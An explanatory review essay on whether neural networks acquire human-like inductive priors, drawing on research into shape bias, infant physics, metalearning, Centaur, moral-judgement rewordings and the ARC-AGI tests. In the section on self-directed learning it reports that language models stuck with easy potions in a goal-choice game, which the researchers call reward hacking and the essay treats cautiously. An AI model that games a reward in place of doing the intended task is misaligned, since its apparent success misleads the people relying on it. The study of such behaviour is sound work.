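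Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) object to the score itself in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. A network that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures scores the same as one that identifies 80% and 20%, although the second recognises both far better. When convolutional networks could choose from all their usual labels, they named the shape in 4% of the conflict pictures on average and the texture in 21%, so about three-quarters of their answers matched neither.

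Burgert and colleagues instead removed one feature at a time and measured how much accuracy fell. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its normal accuracy when they smoothed away texture, and 83% when they cut each picture into nine squares and shuffled them, which disrupts an object's overall shape. Shuffling 36 squares also breaks up the shapes of the object's parts. In that test, the same network kept only 28%, a ResNet-50 with more modern training kept 62%, and people kept 76%. The researchers conclude that the older networks relied mainly on local shape, not texture.

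*Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) explains that the two kinds of test measure different things. Conflict pictures show which cue determines the response when cues conflict, while removing a cue shows how much ordinary recognition depends on it. A network's prior matters most when cues conflict, so conflict tests remain relevant despite the pictures' flaws. Both kinds of test show a large gap between people and the older networks, but they point to different causes.

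The development of human vision may explain part of the gap. Newborns see a blurred, pale world with little contrast, whereas networks are usually trained on sharp pictures from the start. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, processed training pictures to imitate vision as it matures from birth to age 25. A ResNet-50 trained on sharp pictures had a shape score of 0.34 on the conflict test. One trained with the strongest version of the developmental processing scored 0.90, compared with 0.88 for children aged four to six and 0.96 for adults. One trained with a milder version scored 0.70 and was 65.0% accurate on ordinary photographs, compared with 63.0% for the network trained on sharp pictures.

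Contrast mattered more than sharpness. Imitating only the development of contrast vision produced a score of 0.73, compared with 0.41 for sharpness alone. Presenting the same stages in a random order weakened the effect. The benefit also appeared on a different test, in which the elements of a scene together form a larger hidden shape. The developmental network recognised 36.2% of these shapes and an ordinary ResNet-50 recognised 8.7%. Two much larger models of the time, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, recognised 15.2% and 21.2%, even though they were told to look for the shape.

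People may also acquire part of their preference for shape through experience. *Changes in Visual Object Recognition Precede the Shape Bias* (Yee, Jones and Smith, 2012) describes earlier findings that between 18 and 24 months, children begin to recognise common objects from very sparse shapes, and that this ability is related to how many nouns they know. *Beyond modeling abstractions* describes an experiment in which 17-month-olds intensively practised names for categories based on shape. They began to extend new names by shape earlier than usual, and their vocabularies grew faster than those of other children. A network that learns to favour shape may therefore be acquiring the preference in a human-like way.

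Models that combine vision with language are closer to people in this respect. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) finds that they tend to go by shape, and that prompting them to use texture changes this only partly. In the tests with daxes and feps, Allen and colleagues also found a moderate overall preference for shape over colour, usually stronger with pictures than with descriptions. In descriptions, models leaned towards whichever feature came first, so they were less likely to go by shape when given "color red and shape cube" than "shape cube and color red". They may have learned this from human writing, since people often mention the most informative feature first. Even so, it is hard to predict how a model will generalise if its prior shifts with word order.

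### Learning from a chick's or a child's view

Comparisons between networks and living learners are often unfair because their experience differs so much. *Modeling Object Recognition in Newborn Chicks using Deep Neural Networks* (2021) notes that machines typically need thousands to millions of labelled pictures to recognise objects, while a chick can learn to do so after seeing a single object. However, the chick watches that object for days and so receives a great many images of it.

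*Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (2023) describes a fairer comparison between newborn chicks and trained networks. The chicks hatched in darkness and then lived alone in a chamber where the only object was a virtual one, shown on a screen from a limited range of angles. They later recognised it from new angles. The researchers trained vision transformers, a general-purpose kind of network, on simulated images of what a chick would see in the chamber. The networks also learned to recognise the object from new angles. Like chicks, they used the fact that views close together in time usually show the same thing.

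This weakens the argument that such learning needs built-in knowledge of objects. But it doesn't explain the preferences chicks have before they see anything, such as their attraction to dots that move like a walking animal. There is no obvious reason why training a network on a chick's later experience would produce those preferences.

In 2024, Wai Keen Vong, Brenden Lake and colleagues similarly trained a network on 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore at times between 6 and 25 months old, along with the words spoken nearby. Given a word and four pictures, the network chose the right picture 62% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. It evidently learned many links between words and objects without any special knowledge of language. But Griffiths and colleagues note that networks trained on this kind of data, or on as few words as a child hears, don't yet handle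 symbols and rules well. A child also chooses where to look and what to pick up, whereas the network only receives the recording.

### What networks learn about physics from video

To test whether a network shares infants' expectations about objects, researchers show it matched pairs of possible and impossible events. If the network predicts video, they measure its prediction error instead of the looking time they would measure in infants. If a ball rolls behind a screen and vanishes, a network that expects objects to persist should make a larger error than when the ball reappears.

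In 2022 Luis Piloto and colleagues trained a network called PLATO on simple animations. It developed several human-like expectations about objects, including that they persist and do not pass through each other, and some of these appeared after only 28 hours of video. But PLATO did not learn to divide scenes into objects, because the researchers supplied that division. Similar networks without it did much worse. The experiment therefore supports the idea that seeing the world as separate objects makes the rest of physics easier to learn.

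Quentin Garrido and colleagues challenged the need for this in 2025 with V-JEPA, a network that learns from natural video without labelled objects. It predicts a compressed description of the missing parts of a video instead of every pixel. V-JEPA picked out the impossible event in 98% of pairs on a test called IntPhys, where guessing would score 50%. On two other tests it scored 66% and 62%. Networks that predict pixels scored close to chance, so what a network is trained to predict affects which expectations it acquires. A version of V-JEPA trained on only about a week of distinct video also did better than chance.

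IntPhys 2, a harder test with more varied and complex scenes, appeared later in 2025. Most of the models tested were close to chance, while people were nearly always right. The networks had probably learned expectations that work in simple scenes but don't generalize as far as human ones. These results are good evidence that experience can produce some infant-like expectations, but they don't show that infants acquire theirs in the same way.

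### How much language does it take?

*Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) estimates that a modern language model learns from about a million times as much data as a child does. The paper attributes this difference to the child's expectations about what a language can be like, which are broad enough to cover every human language but narrow enough to make one learnable.

Pretraining can give a network some human-like priors, but only with a lot of text. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) describes a test of RoBERTa language models pretrained on different amounts of text. In one version of such a test, every sentence in one category has a main verb ending in "-ing" and contains the word "the", while sentences in the other category have neither feature. The model then classifies new sentences with only one of the features, which shows whether it learned the grammatical rule about the verb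 or the surface rule about the word "the". The models could represent both kinds of feature after relatively little pretraining, but they began to prefer grammatical rules when generalising only after more than a billion words, at least ten times the highest estimate of what a child hears.

RoBERTa is small by current standards, but larger models are also only partly human-like. *Implicit In-Context Learning* (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini on artificial languages from experiments with people. When learning a made-up grammar, both models followed the human pattern closely. When learning word endings, o3-mini applied them with varying probability, as adults do, while GPT-4o was strongly influenced by how many different words took each ending. A human-like result on one language task is therefore weak evidence that a model will be human-like on another.

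*Learning to Learn a Language* also shows that a useful prior for language need not come from people. The researchers trained a transformer on sequences from randomly generated systems of cause and effect, each treated as a separate "language". Because each language was new, memorising one would not have helped. The network never saw human text in training, but it still learned to predict natural language from a passage in its input.

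### Architecture or starting weights?

Griffiths and colleagues' claim that pretrained networks can have entirely different priors from networks trained from scratch rests largely on metalearning, in which a network practises on many related tasks and is trained to learn new ones quickly. In their example, the tasks involve learning categories of objects. If the practice categories always depend on shape, the network should come to expect shape to matter in the next one. The same network should come to expect colour if the labels are changed to always depend on colour. The prior depends on the practice tasks, so it will be human-like only if those tasks reward human ways of generalising.

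Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, tested how much architecture still matters when metalearning has set a network's starting weights. They trained 430 networks of four kinds: simple layered networks, convolutional networks, LSTMs (which read their input in sequence) and transformers. For each kind, they compared random starting weights with metalearned ones. One task was to learn 20 unfamiliar handwritten characters from five examples of each, where guessing would succeed 5% of the time.

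| Architecture | Random start, 200 training steps | Metalearned start, 1 step | Metalearned on ancient alphabets only, 1 step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple layered network | 28.5% | 75.3% | 60.1% |
| Convolutional network | 73.6% | 94.9% | 89.8% |
| LSTM | 8.3% | 26.0% | 10.7% |
| Transformer | 11.9% | 89.6% | 55.4% |

The transformer did far worse than the convolutional network when both started from random weights, but nearly caught up when given good starting weights. On an easier task, learning simple rules about coloured shapes, metalearning almost eliminated the differences between architectures. Architecture still mattered when the practice tasks were less varied. When practice was limited to ancient alphabets, the convolutional network lost about five percentage points and the transformer lost 34.

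Metalearned priors failed badly on tasks far from the practice tasks. In another experiment, networks learned to find the remainder after division. They practised with divisors from 1 to 20 and were then tested on divisors from 21 to 40. After 20 examples in picture form, the layered network had a mean squared error of about 0.2 on the familiar divisors, a typical error of about half a unit, and 62 on the new ones, a typical error of about 8.

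More data didn't always help. With noisy answers for every whole number from 0 to 99, a metalearned LSTM that received numbers in binary form had a squared error of 113 after one training step, while one with random weights had an error of 38. A similar LSTM produced curves like those it had practised on, even though the data clearly didn't match them. Like Ben in the number game, it had gained a strong prior from practice that was wrong for the new problem. These small networks took only one training step, so the figures are weak evidence about large models trained for much longer. But they show that starting weights can supply a strong prior in very different architectures, and that this prior may be useful only for tasks similar to those that produced it.

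### Bodies and affordances

Knowledge of what a body can do is harder for networks to acquire, because most have no body and people seldom describe how they walk or climb. In 2025 Clemens Bartnik, Iris Groen and colleagues asked people which of six ways of moving, such as walking, swimming or climbing, were possible in photographs of indoor and outdoor places. They also recorded brain activity while people viewed the photographs. Areas of the visual cortex that respond to scenes represented these possibilities separately from the objects and materials in view, even when people were doing a different task.

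Networks trained to recognise objects or scenes matched human patterns for these affordances less well than they matched human patterns for objects. Training networks directly on people's answers about movement improved the match, but no network fully captured how people perceive the affordances. Photographs therefore contain some of the relevant information, but ordinary training objectives do little to make a network organise scenes by what a human body could do in them.

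Qihui Xu and colleagues found a related limit in language models in 2025, when they compared human and model ratings of about 4,400 words. The models' ratings were closest to people's on qualities that do not depend on the senses or movement, such as how pleasant a word is. They were less close on sensory qualities, and furthest on how much a word involves actions of the hands, feet or other body parts. Models also trained on images were closer to people on visual qualities.

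We would expect this pattern if text records some kinds of human experience better than others. But the study is only indirect evidence about affordances, because rating a word's connection with the foot differs from judging whether a step is climbable. The improvement from images suggests that some of the gap comes from missing data, which video or a robot's own experience might supply.

### Do capable networks converge?

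In 2024 Minyoung Huh, Phillip Isola and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that capable networks are converging on a shared representation of reality. They argued that photographs and sentences are different records of the same world, so networks that learn either well enough should treat the same things as similar. If people share that representation too, networks might acquire human-like priors as a result of becoming more capable.

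The researchers tested the idea with captioned pictures. They checked whether pictures that were close neighbours in a vision network's representation had captions that were close neighbours in a language model's representation. The overlap was greater for language models that predicted text better, but the highest score was only about 0.16, on a scale where 1 means identical neighbours. The researchers left open whether this was strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement with much still unexplained.

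In 2026, Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić found that common similarity scores tend to rise with network size even when the similarity is due to chance. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, though different networks still tended to place the same items close together.

Networks may also agree because they share training material, not because that material reflects reality. People chose what to photograph and what to write in the captions, so vision and language models learn from records already shaped by human interests. This could help networks become more human-like, but it makes their agreement weaker evidence that any capable learner would learn the same things.

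In a direct comparison, language models agreed with people about broad categories but not about the categories' internal structure. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) used classic psychological data on 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as birds and furniture. It grouped the items by their internal representations in more than 40 language models and compared these groups with the human categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models' best layers averaged about 0.55. Larger models did not always score higher. BERT-large, with 340 million adjustable weights, scored 0.60 and matched or beat models a hundred times larger.

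People also rate some members of a category as more typical than others, so a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. Most models' representations correlated with these ratings at below 0.2. The researchers used representations of single words before any context affects them, which may understate how well the models capture typicality. They also couldn't test closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude. Typicality affects how people generalise. Someone who learns that robins have a disease may expect it in other birds more readily than someone who learns that penguins have it. Two learners with the same categories can therefore draw different conclusions from the same fact if they differ in which members they treat as typical.

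### What do the ARC-AGI tests show?

François Chollet, a software engineer and AI researcher, designed the first ARC test in 2019 to rely on core knowledge, such as ideas of objects, counting, symmetry and goals, and as little else as possible. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out how the first grid in each pair becomes the second, then apply the same change to a new grid. In ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, players must discover the rules and aims of unfamiliar games.

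Scores have risen quickly. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, reported in *Claude Opus 5* (2026) that this model scored 97.5% on the first test. People can solve every game in ARC-AGI-3, but the best model scored 0.5% in the months after the test's release. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software for connecting models to the games, and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working memory.

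Scores like these are strong evidence that networks can solve problems built around core knowledge, but much weaker evidence that they have human priors. The puzzles' designers try to give enough information to identify one intended answer, so a system can propose many rules, reject those that don't fit, and succeed without finding the human rule the most natural. Developers can also train models on large numbers of similar puzzles, which may produce a prior that suits the test but not much else, as practice with small divisors did. The two scores for GPT-6 Astra show that software outside the model can also make a large difference to the score.

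Dubey and colleagues found that disguising the objects in a video game slowed people down. Running the same test on a model could be a more revealing use of such games. If the model relies on human expectations about objects, the disguise should slow it down in a similar way. If the disguise makes no difference, the model is probably solving the game in some other way, even if it scores highly.

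## How can a deep match be told from a superficial one?

When a network gives the same answers as people on every case in a test, the match is deep if the network generalises for similar reasons, and it should then persist when the cases change. Otherwise the match is superficial and may fail in new cases. The test alone can't distinguish the two. The distinction is harder to draw because people use "deep" to mean three different things: the same answers in new cases, the same internal representations, and the same causal mechanism.

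### Three kinds of sameness

In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of explanation for a system that processes information. The computational level concerns what the system works out and why. The algorithmic level concerns how it represents information and what steps it takes. The implementational level concerns the physical parts, such as neurons or chips, that carry out those steps.

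Three hypothetical post-office clerks sell stamps at 7 pence each. Carla has memorised the prices for up to 12 stamps. Dev makes a tally mark for each stamp and adds 7 for each mark. Elif multiplies the number of stamps by 10 and subtracts three times the number. All three charge the same for up to 12 stamps. If somebody orders 13, Carla has to guess, while Dev and Elif both charge 91 pence. Dev and Elif match at the computational level for every order, but they differ at the algorithmic level because they take different steps.

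Elif might also keep a tally like Dev's, but only for the stock book. Both desks would then hold the same representation, but rubbing out a mark would change only the price Dev charges. Two systems can therefore share a representation without sharing the mechanism that produces their answers. If Dev bought a machine that added 7 for each mark, he would change only the implementational level.

Nobody expects a network to match people at the implementational level. Most users want a network to give the same answers as people in new cases, but nobody can test every new case. Evidence about representations and mechanisms is valuable mainly because it can give a reason to expect agreement in untested cases.

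### Changing a few words

In moral judgement, a close match between a model and people failed when the cases changed. In 2023 Danica Dillion and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate 464 moral scenarios from earlier psychology studies, ranging from yelling at a waiter to seriously harming someone. Its ratings correlated with people's at 0.95, and the correlation held across ages and genders. The result suggested that language models might replace human participants in some studies.

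Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, took 30 of these scenarios and reworded each one slightly, but in a way that changed its meaning a great deal. They recruited 400 Americans online, 374 of whom passed an attention check. Each person rated either the original or the reworded versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four models received the same instructions plus some example ratings, and the researchers averaged ten runs of each model. The instructions warned that some of the behaviour would seem bizarre and that this was not an error.

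| Original, with the change in brackets | People: original | People: reworded | GPT-4o mini: original | GPT-4o mini: reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame (shave) him | −2.94 | 0.48 | −3.90 | −3.82 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully (rightfully) convicted prisoners | 2.60 | −1.35 | 3.86 | 3.81 |
| Closing a lift door on an elderly neighbour (mosquito) | −2.36 | 1.22 | −3.47 | −3.28 |
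| Finding a costly briefcase and looking for its owner (key) | 3.36 | −0.47 | 3.64 | 3.74 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats (rats) | −2.78 | 1.24 | −3.96 | −1.59 |
| Helping a man in a wheelchair across (into) a busy junction | 3.32 | 1.76 | 3.76 | 3.60 |

On the original scenarios, all four models' ratings correlated with people's at between 0.97 and 0.99. On the reworded ones, the correlation fell to 0.46 for GPT-3.5, 0.53 for GPT-4o mini, 0.64 for Llama 3.1 and 0.61 for Centaur, a version of Llama further trained on human choices. People's average ratings differed by 2.20 points between the two versions of a scenario. The models' ratings differed less, by 0.42 points for GPT-4o mini, 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 1.18 for Llama and 1.25 for Centaur.

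The high correlations are easy to achieve because people consider every original act clearly good or clearly bad. A rater who gave +1 to each of the 16 good acts and −1 to each of the 14 bad ones would also correlate with people's average ratings at 0.99. For the reworded versions, a system that ignored every change and repeated the human ratings of the originals would correlate with people's ratings at 0.54. The two GPT models did no better than this, and Llama and Centaur did only slightly better.

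Schröder and colleagues' conclusion that the models generalise according to similarities in text, not in meaning, is too strong, because the models did respond to some changes of meaning. GPT-4o mini's rating rose by 2.4 points when rats replaced cats. Its rating also changed more than people's did when copying a classmate's answer sheet became copying the classmate's notes. People's ratings are an imperfect standard too. On average, people still approved of helping a man in a wheelchair into a busy junction, so some of them probably misread the sentence or interpreted it charitably.

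GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 both date from 2024, so these results are weak evidence about current models. A fair retest would need new rewordings, since later models may have been trained on the published ones.

A similar problem arises with tests of whether models can keep track of what other people believe. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested 41 models with public weights. In each of 192 short passages, a character puts an object somewhere and somebody else moves it while the character is either present or absent. The passage ends with words such as "John thinks the book is in the", and the researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to the two places. They also had data from 613 people who each completed one passage.

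People were right 82.7% of the time, the best models 74.5% and the average model 56.4%. Only 14 of the 41 models responded reliably to whether the character had seen the move. No model's probabilities fully accounted for people's answers, because knowing whether the character had seen the move always improved the prediction of what people would say.

Like people, the models were more likely to attribute a false belief after "John thinks" than after "John looks in", and the size of this effect in people fell within the range found in models. The statistics of language could therefore explain this smaller habit in people, but they don't yet explain people's main ability to track beliefs. Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points with each tenfold increase in a model's size, and the largest models in the main analysis had about 32 billion weights. Much larger models may therefore come closer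 to human accuracy.

### Centaur and its critics

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, set out to predict human behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words. They collected 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments and wrote out each person's session as text. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on this text to produce Centaur, using a form of LoRA in which the added weights amounted to only 0.15% of Llama's own.

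They scored each model by its average negative log-likelihood, −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the choice the person actually made. Lower scores are better. The comparison models were Llama without the fine-tuning and models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Psychologists' models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
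| A familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, absent from the fine-tuning data | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

A score of 0.44 means that Centaur typically gave people's actual choices a probability of 64%, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the psychologists' models. Centaur beat the psychologists' models in all but one of the familiar experiments for which the researchers had such a model. Its advantage in the new tasks is good evidence that it learned more than the answers of particular people. However, some of these tasks were only moderately new. For example, one was a game with three options, and the training data already included games with two options and games with more than three.

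Binz and colleagues also had Centaur make its own choices, instead of predicting a person's next choice from earlier ones. In one game, players choose between spaceships that each usually fly to a particular planet but sometimes to another. Suppose the red ship usually goes to planet A, but this time it goes to planet B, where the player finds treasure. A player who simply repeats rewarded choices will take the red ship again, while one who considers the usual routes will switch to the blue ship, which normally flies to planet B. Some people follow the first strategy, some the second, and some a mixture, and Centaur's simulated players showed much the same range.

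*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) acknowledges this resemblance but points out that Centaur has no explicit mechanism for evaluating a first move by where it is likely to lead. However, a network may develop such a mechanism during training without anyone designing it, so the lack of an explicit one does not establish whether Centaur works the way people do, and neither does the similar pattern of choices.

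Another criticism is that Centaur may do well without understanding the tasks. *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025) reports three tests on the four tasks where Centaur had matched people best:

- With the instructions removed, Centaur still beat the psychologists' models on all four tasks.
- With a misleading instruction always to answer "J", it also beat them on all four.
- With everything removed except the person's earlier choices, it beat them on two.

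Centaur did better with the original text than in any of these conditions, so it made some use of that text. The misleading instruction is a questionable test of understanding because Centaur had to predict what a person would do, and the record showed that this person didn't always choose J. A sensible human forecaster would have ignored the instruction too. The other two tests are more informative. People tend to repeat or alternate their choices in regular ways, and a model can learn these patterns without knowing what the choices are about, so a low negative log-likelihood is weak evidence of human-like reasoning about the task.

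In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and colleagues (2025) accept that the collection of experiments is valuable but question what Centaur adds to psychology. They found that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, whereas people commonly remember about seven, according to the news report *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*. Centaur can refer back to its whole input, so it has no obvious counterpart to this human limit. An experiment with seven digits or fewer would not reveal the difference. Bowers compares a model and a mind to a digital and an analogue clock, which can agree on the time but work differently.

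Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argue that Centaur leads towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. They note that its creators first called it a unified model of human cognition, then softened this claim when they published. In the published version, turning Centaur into a theory of cognition is the next step.

Binz and colleagues show one way a model that isn't a theory could help produce one. They studied how people choose between two products, each rated positively or negatively by four experts of differing reliability. Another language model produced the hypothesis that people count the positive ratings and consult the most reliable expert only to break a tie. Centaur correctly predicted some choices that this rule missed, in which people preferred a product with fewer positive ratings but the support of a more reliable expert. The researchers then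 wrote a simple rule that weighed both considerations, and it fitted people's choices about as well as Centaur did. The new rule is a theory that psychologists can understand and test, whether or not Centaur works like a person.

### Choosing cases that can separate explanations

Overall accuracy reveals little about whether two learners work alike, because they can get the same number of answers right and make entirely different mistakes. Error consistency measures whether they succeed and fail on the same cases. If c_obs is the share of cases on which both are right or both are wrong, and c_exp is the share expected by chance given their accuracies, then

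κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Suppose a person and a network each identify 80 of 100 pictures correctly. If their mistakes are unrelated, we would expect both to be right on 64 pictures and both to be wrong on 4, so c_exp is 0.68. If they are instead both right on 76 and both wrong on 16, c_obs is 0.92 and κ is 0.75. A κ of 0 means no more overlap than expected by chance, and a κ of 1 means complete overlap.

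Two observers can have a high κ for reasons unrelated to how they recognise objects. If 16 of the pictures are badly blurred, for example, any two observers may fail on them. The measure also becomes less useful as accuracy rises, because very accurate learners make few mistakes to compare.

Researchers can learn more from each case by searching for stimuli on which candidate explanations disagree. Suppose two models of human judgement agree on 99% of ordinary cases. If a researcher picks twenty cases at random, there is an 82% chance that the models agree on all of them. The researcher can learn far more by finding twenty cases on which the models differ and testing people on those. In the number game, 53 was such a case for Anna and Ben. Schröder and colleagues' rewordings did something similar for moral judgement, since a rater who follows the wording should answer differently from one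 who follows the meaning.

This method can only compare explanations that somebody has already thought of, and it may lead to cases so strange that people answer almost at random. A model that fails on such cases differs from people in some way, but the difference may matter little in ordinary use.

### What learners do when nobody sets a goal

Most of these tests give people and models the same question, but human priors also include drives, which affect what people choose to do. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared 175 people with five language models in a game where players chose their own goals.

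On each turn, a player chose one of six potions and tried to make it by putting ingredients in the right order. Some potions needed two ingredients and others four, and some recipes contained clues to others. After a short practice, players had 144 turns to choose potions freely. They then took an unannounced test on every recipe, for no extra reward. The models played a text version, 50 times each.

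People typically learned one recipe after another and then rehearsed them in turn. While they could choose which potion to make, they succeeded on 40% of turns, and they later scored 64% on a test of the same six recipes. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B succeeded more often than people during free choice but did worse on the test. The models had mostly stuck with easy potions and repeated what already worked. Molinaro and colleagues call this reward hacking, although neither people nor models had been told to learn every recipe.

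Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved most like people. It had a similar preference for easy potions, repeated its goals about as often, and learned the six recipes almost perfectly, but its choices of potion were less varied than people's. Centaur's choices were unlike people's in most respects, despite its training on millions of human decisions. In its overall pattern of behaviour, every model was further from the most similar human than people typically were from theirs.

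Asking two of the models to behave like the student participants made little difference. The researchers' conclusions also stayed the same when a newer model, GPT-5.4, played the same on-screen version that people played.

Observing free choices comes closer to measuring something like a drive than asking set questions does. Curiosity or a wish for mastery may have led people to learn recipes that earned them nothing. But a game about making potions also suggests a goal, and developers train models to complete tasks successfully. A model that keeps making the same potion may be following the instructions as it interprets them. Researchers would need to test the model in a wider range of situations to distinguish a lasting preference from an interpretation of this game.

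### Looking inside the network

Binz and colleagues reported that fine-tuning on human choices made Centaur's internal representations better than Llama's at predicting brain activity. They used brain scans of 94 people playing a version of the spaceship game, and trained a simple statistical model to predict each person's brain activity from Centaur's activations, the numbers inside the network as it processed the same events. The result is evidence that the network and the brain contain related information, but it doesn't show that they use it in the same way, since any system that tracks choices and rewards will have something in common with a brain that does so.

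To test for a shared mechanism, researchers need to change a representation and see whether behaviour changes as predicted. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, ran this test on the realisation effect, a pattern in human gambling. People tend to take more risk after a loss on paper, such as a fall in the price of shares they still own, because they might still win the money back. They tend to take less risk once the loss is final.

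Language models responded to the difference between paper and settled outcomes, but not in the human way. Larger settled losses made them bet more. Walsh and Barkett then looked for a representation of the difference inside Gemma 3 4B, a small model:

1. They gave it 756 pairs of prompts that differed in whether an outcome was settled or still open.
2. They recorded its activations at one layer and calculated the difference between the two averages, v = μ_settled − μ_open.
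3. They checked that activations for new prompts about settled outcomes lay further in the direction of v than those for open outcomes.
4. They added multiples of v to the activations while the model decided how much to bet, and subtracted v in a separate run.

The third step worked, so Gemma's activations contain information about whether an outcome is settled. If Gemma used this direction to decide its bets, adding v and subtracting it should have had opposite effects. Instead, subtracting v raised the average bet by about 12 francs and adding it raised the average by 7 to 15, on a scale that ran up to 1,000. The median change was zero every time. Like the tally Elif keeps for the stock book, the representation was there but did not appear to determine the answer.

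Adding v hardly changed Gemma's answers even when the researchers asked it directly whether an outcome was settled. The proportion of "settled" answers rose only from 14% to 20%. The null result may therefore reflect an intervention that was too weak, or Gemma may use the same information in a form that v doesn't capture. The language models also didn't show the human pattern to begin with, so there was no human-like behaviour for a human-like mechanism to explain. The main lesson of the experiment is that finding a human concept in a network's activations is not enough to show that the network acts on it.

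### Are language models irreducibly alien?

*You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) argues that, for language, models are similar enough to people for the comparison to be worth making, though one could conclude the opposite from such results. The paper replies to commentaries in the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, including one by the linguist Philip Resnik. He imagined aliens who learn to produce language by reading everything humans have written, and asked why anybody would expect their brains to work like ours. He also pointed out that nature can solve one problem in two different ways, since sharks find prey by sensing electric fields while dolphins use echoes.

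Futrell and Mahowald accept that a behavioural match doesn't establish a match at Marr's algorithmic level. But they expect more convergence than Resnik does, because they doubt that the brain handles sounds, grammar and meaning as separately as he suggests. They also cite research that found grammatical structure inside language models, in some cases by changing the models' representations and observing the effect on the output.

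One of their examples shows how a network can move from a superficial rule to a deeper one. To turn "the boy can run" into a question, a learner could move either the first auxiliary verb, such as "can" or "is", or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. Both rules give "can the boy run?" But for "the boy who is smiling can run", the first-auxiliary rule gives "is the boy who smiling can run?", while the main-clause rule gives the correct question, "can the boy who is smiling run?" In 2018 Tom McCoy and colleagues found that some networks learned a rule based on word order. Kabir Ahuja and colleagues later trained networks on the same data with a different and more realistic objective, and these learned the rule based on sentence structure. The data allowed both rules, so changing the objective must have altered the networks' prior.

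Critics have also argued that we can learn nothing about human language from a model that can learn languages no human community would speak. In a 2024 study co-written by Futrell and Mahowald, every such "impossible" variant of English was harder for language models to learn than English itself. People may also be less restricted than these critics assume. In a 2003 experiment, participants learned an impossible version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real language.

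Futrell and Mahowald don't claim that current models share all human priors, and they accept that models sometimes analyse sentences wrongly or generalise differently from people. Their argument is strongest for grammar, because text displays grammatical structure in almost every sentence. It gives much less reason to expect convergence on drives, whose effects on behaviour people may never write down. Futrell and Mahowald think dolphin scientists would learn a great deal by studying the sharks. The dolphins would have to find out, among other things, whether the different mechanisms lead to different behaviour.

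## What does a behavioural match leave undetermined in unfamiliar cases?

Suppose a network and a group of people judge 3,000 familiar cases, chosen at random, and never disagree. If they disagreed on 0.1% or more of all familiar cases, the chance of this result would be at most about 5% (0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.05). We can therefore be 95% confident that they disagree on at most about 0.1% of familiar cases. But the test included no unfamiliar cases, so the disagreement rate for those could be anything from 0 to 100%.

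If 5% of the cases in use are unfamiliar, the overall rate of disagreement is

0.95 × p_familiar + 0.05 × p_unfamiliar

and it could lie anywhere from 0 to about 5.1%. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the second term. Three million more familiar cases without a disagreement would lower the ceiling only to 5.0%. Just 59 unfamiliar cases without one would lower it to about 0.34%, at a combined confidence of about 90%. However, the examiner would have to pick those 59 at random from the unfamiliar cases that will arise in use, and usually nobody knows in advance what these will be.

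### What would narrow the range?

This calculation assumes nothing about how the network generalises. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a theorem that shows what further knowledge would help. For questions with yes-or-no answers, and leaving out a small allowance for working from samples, it states that

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

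Here h is the rule the network has learned, S is the distribution of familiar cases and T the distribution of cases in use. The other terms are as follows:

- ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the shares of cases in S and in T on which the rule gives a different answer from people.
- ½ d(S, T) measures how far familiar cases can hide a difference between rules. Take any two rules the network could have learned, and find how often they disagree in S and how often in T. The term is the largest gap between these two rates for any pair of rules.
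- λ is the combined error, in S and T together, of the single rule that does best across both.

Anna and Ben's number game shows how the middle term works. Suppose a learner considers only two rules, "multiples of 10", which is the true one, and "anything from 10 to 80", and the familiar cases are 20, 40, 50 and 70. The rules agree on these numbers but disagree on 53 and 90. If every case in use were like 53 and 90, the gap would be 1 and the theorem would guarantee nothing. If only 5% were, the gap would be 0.05, and it could not be larger whatever rules the learner considered. For a network with an error of 0.1% on familiar cases, the theorem therefore gives the same ceiling of 5.1% as before, provided λ is zero.

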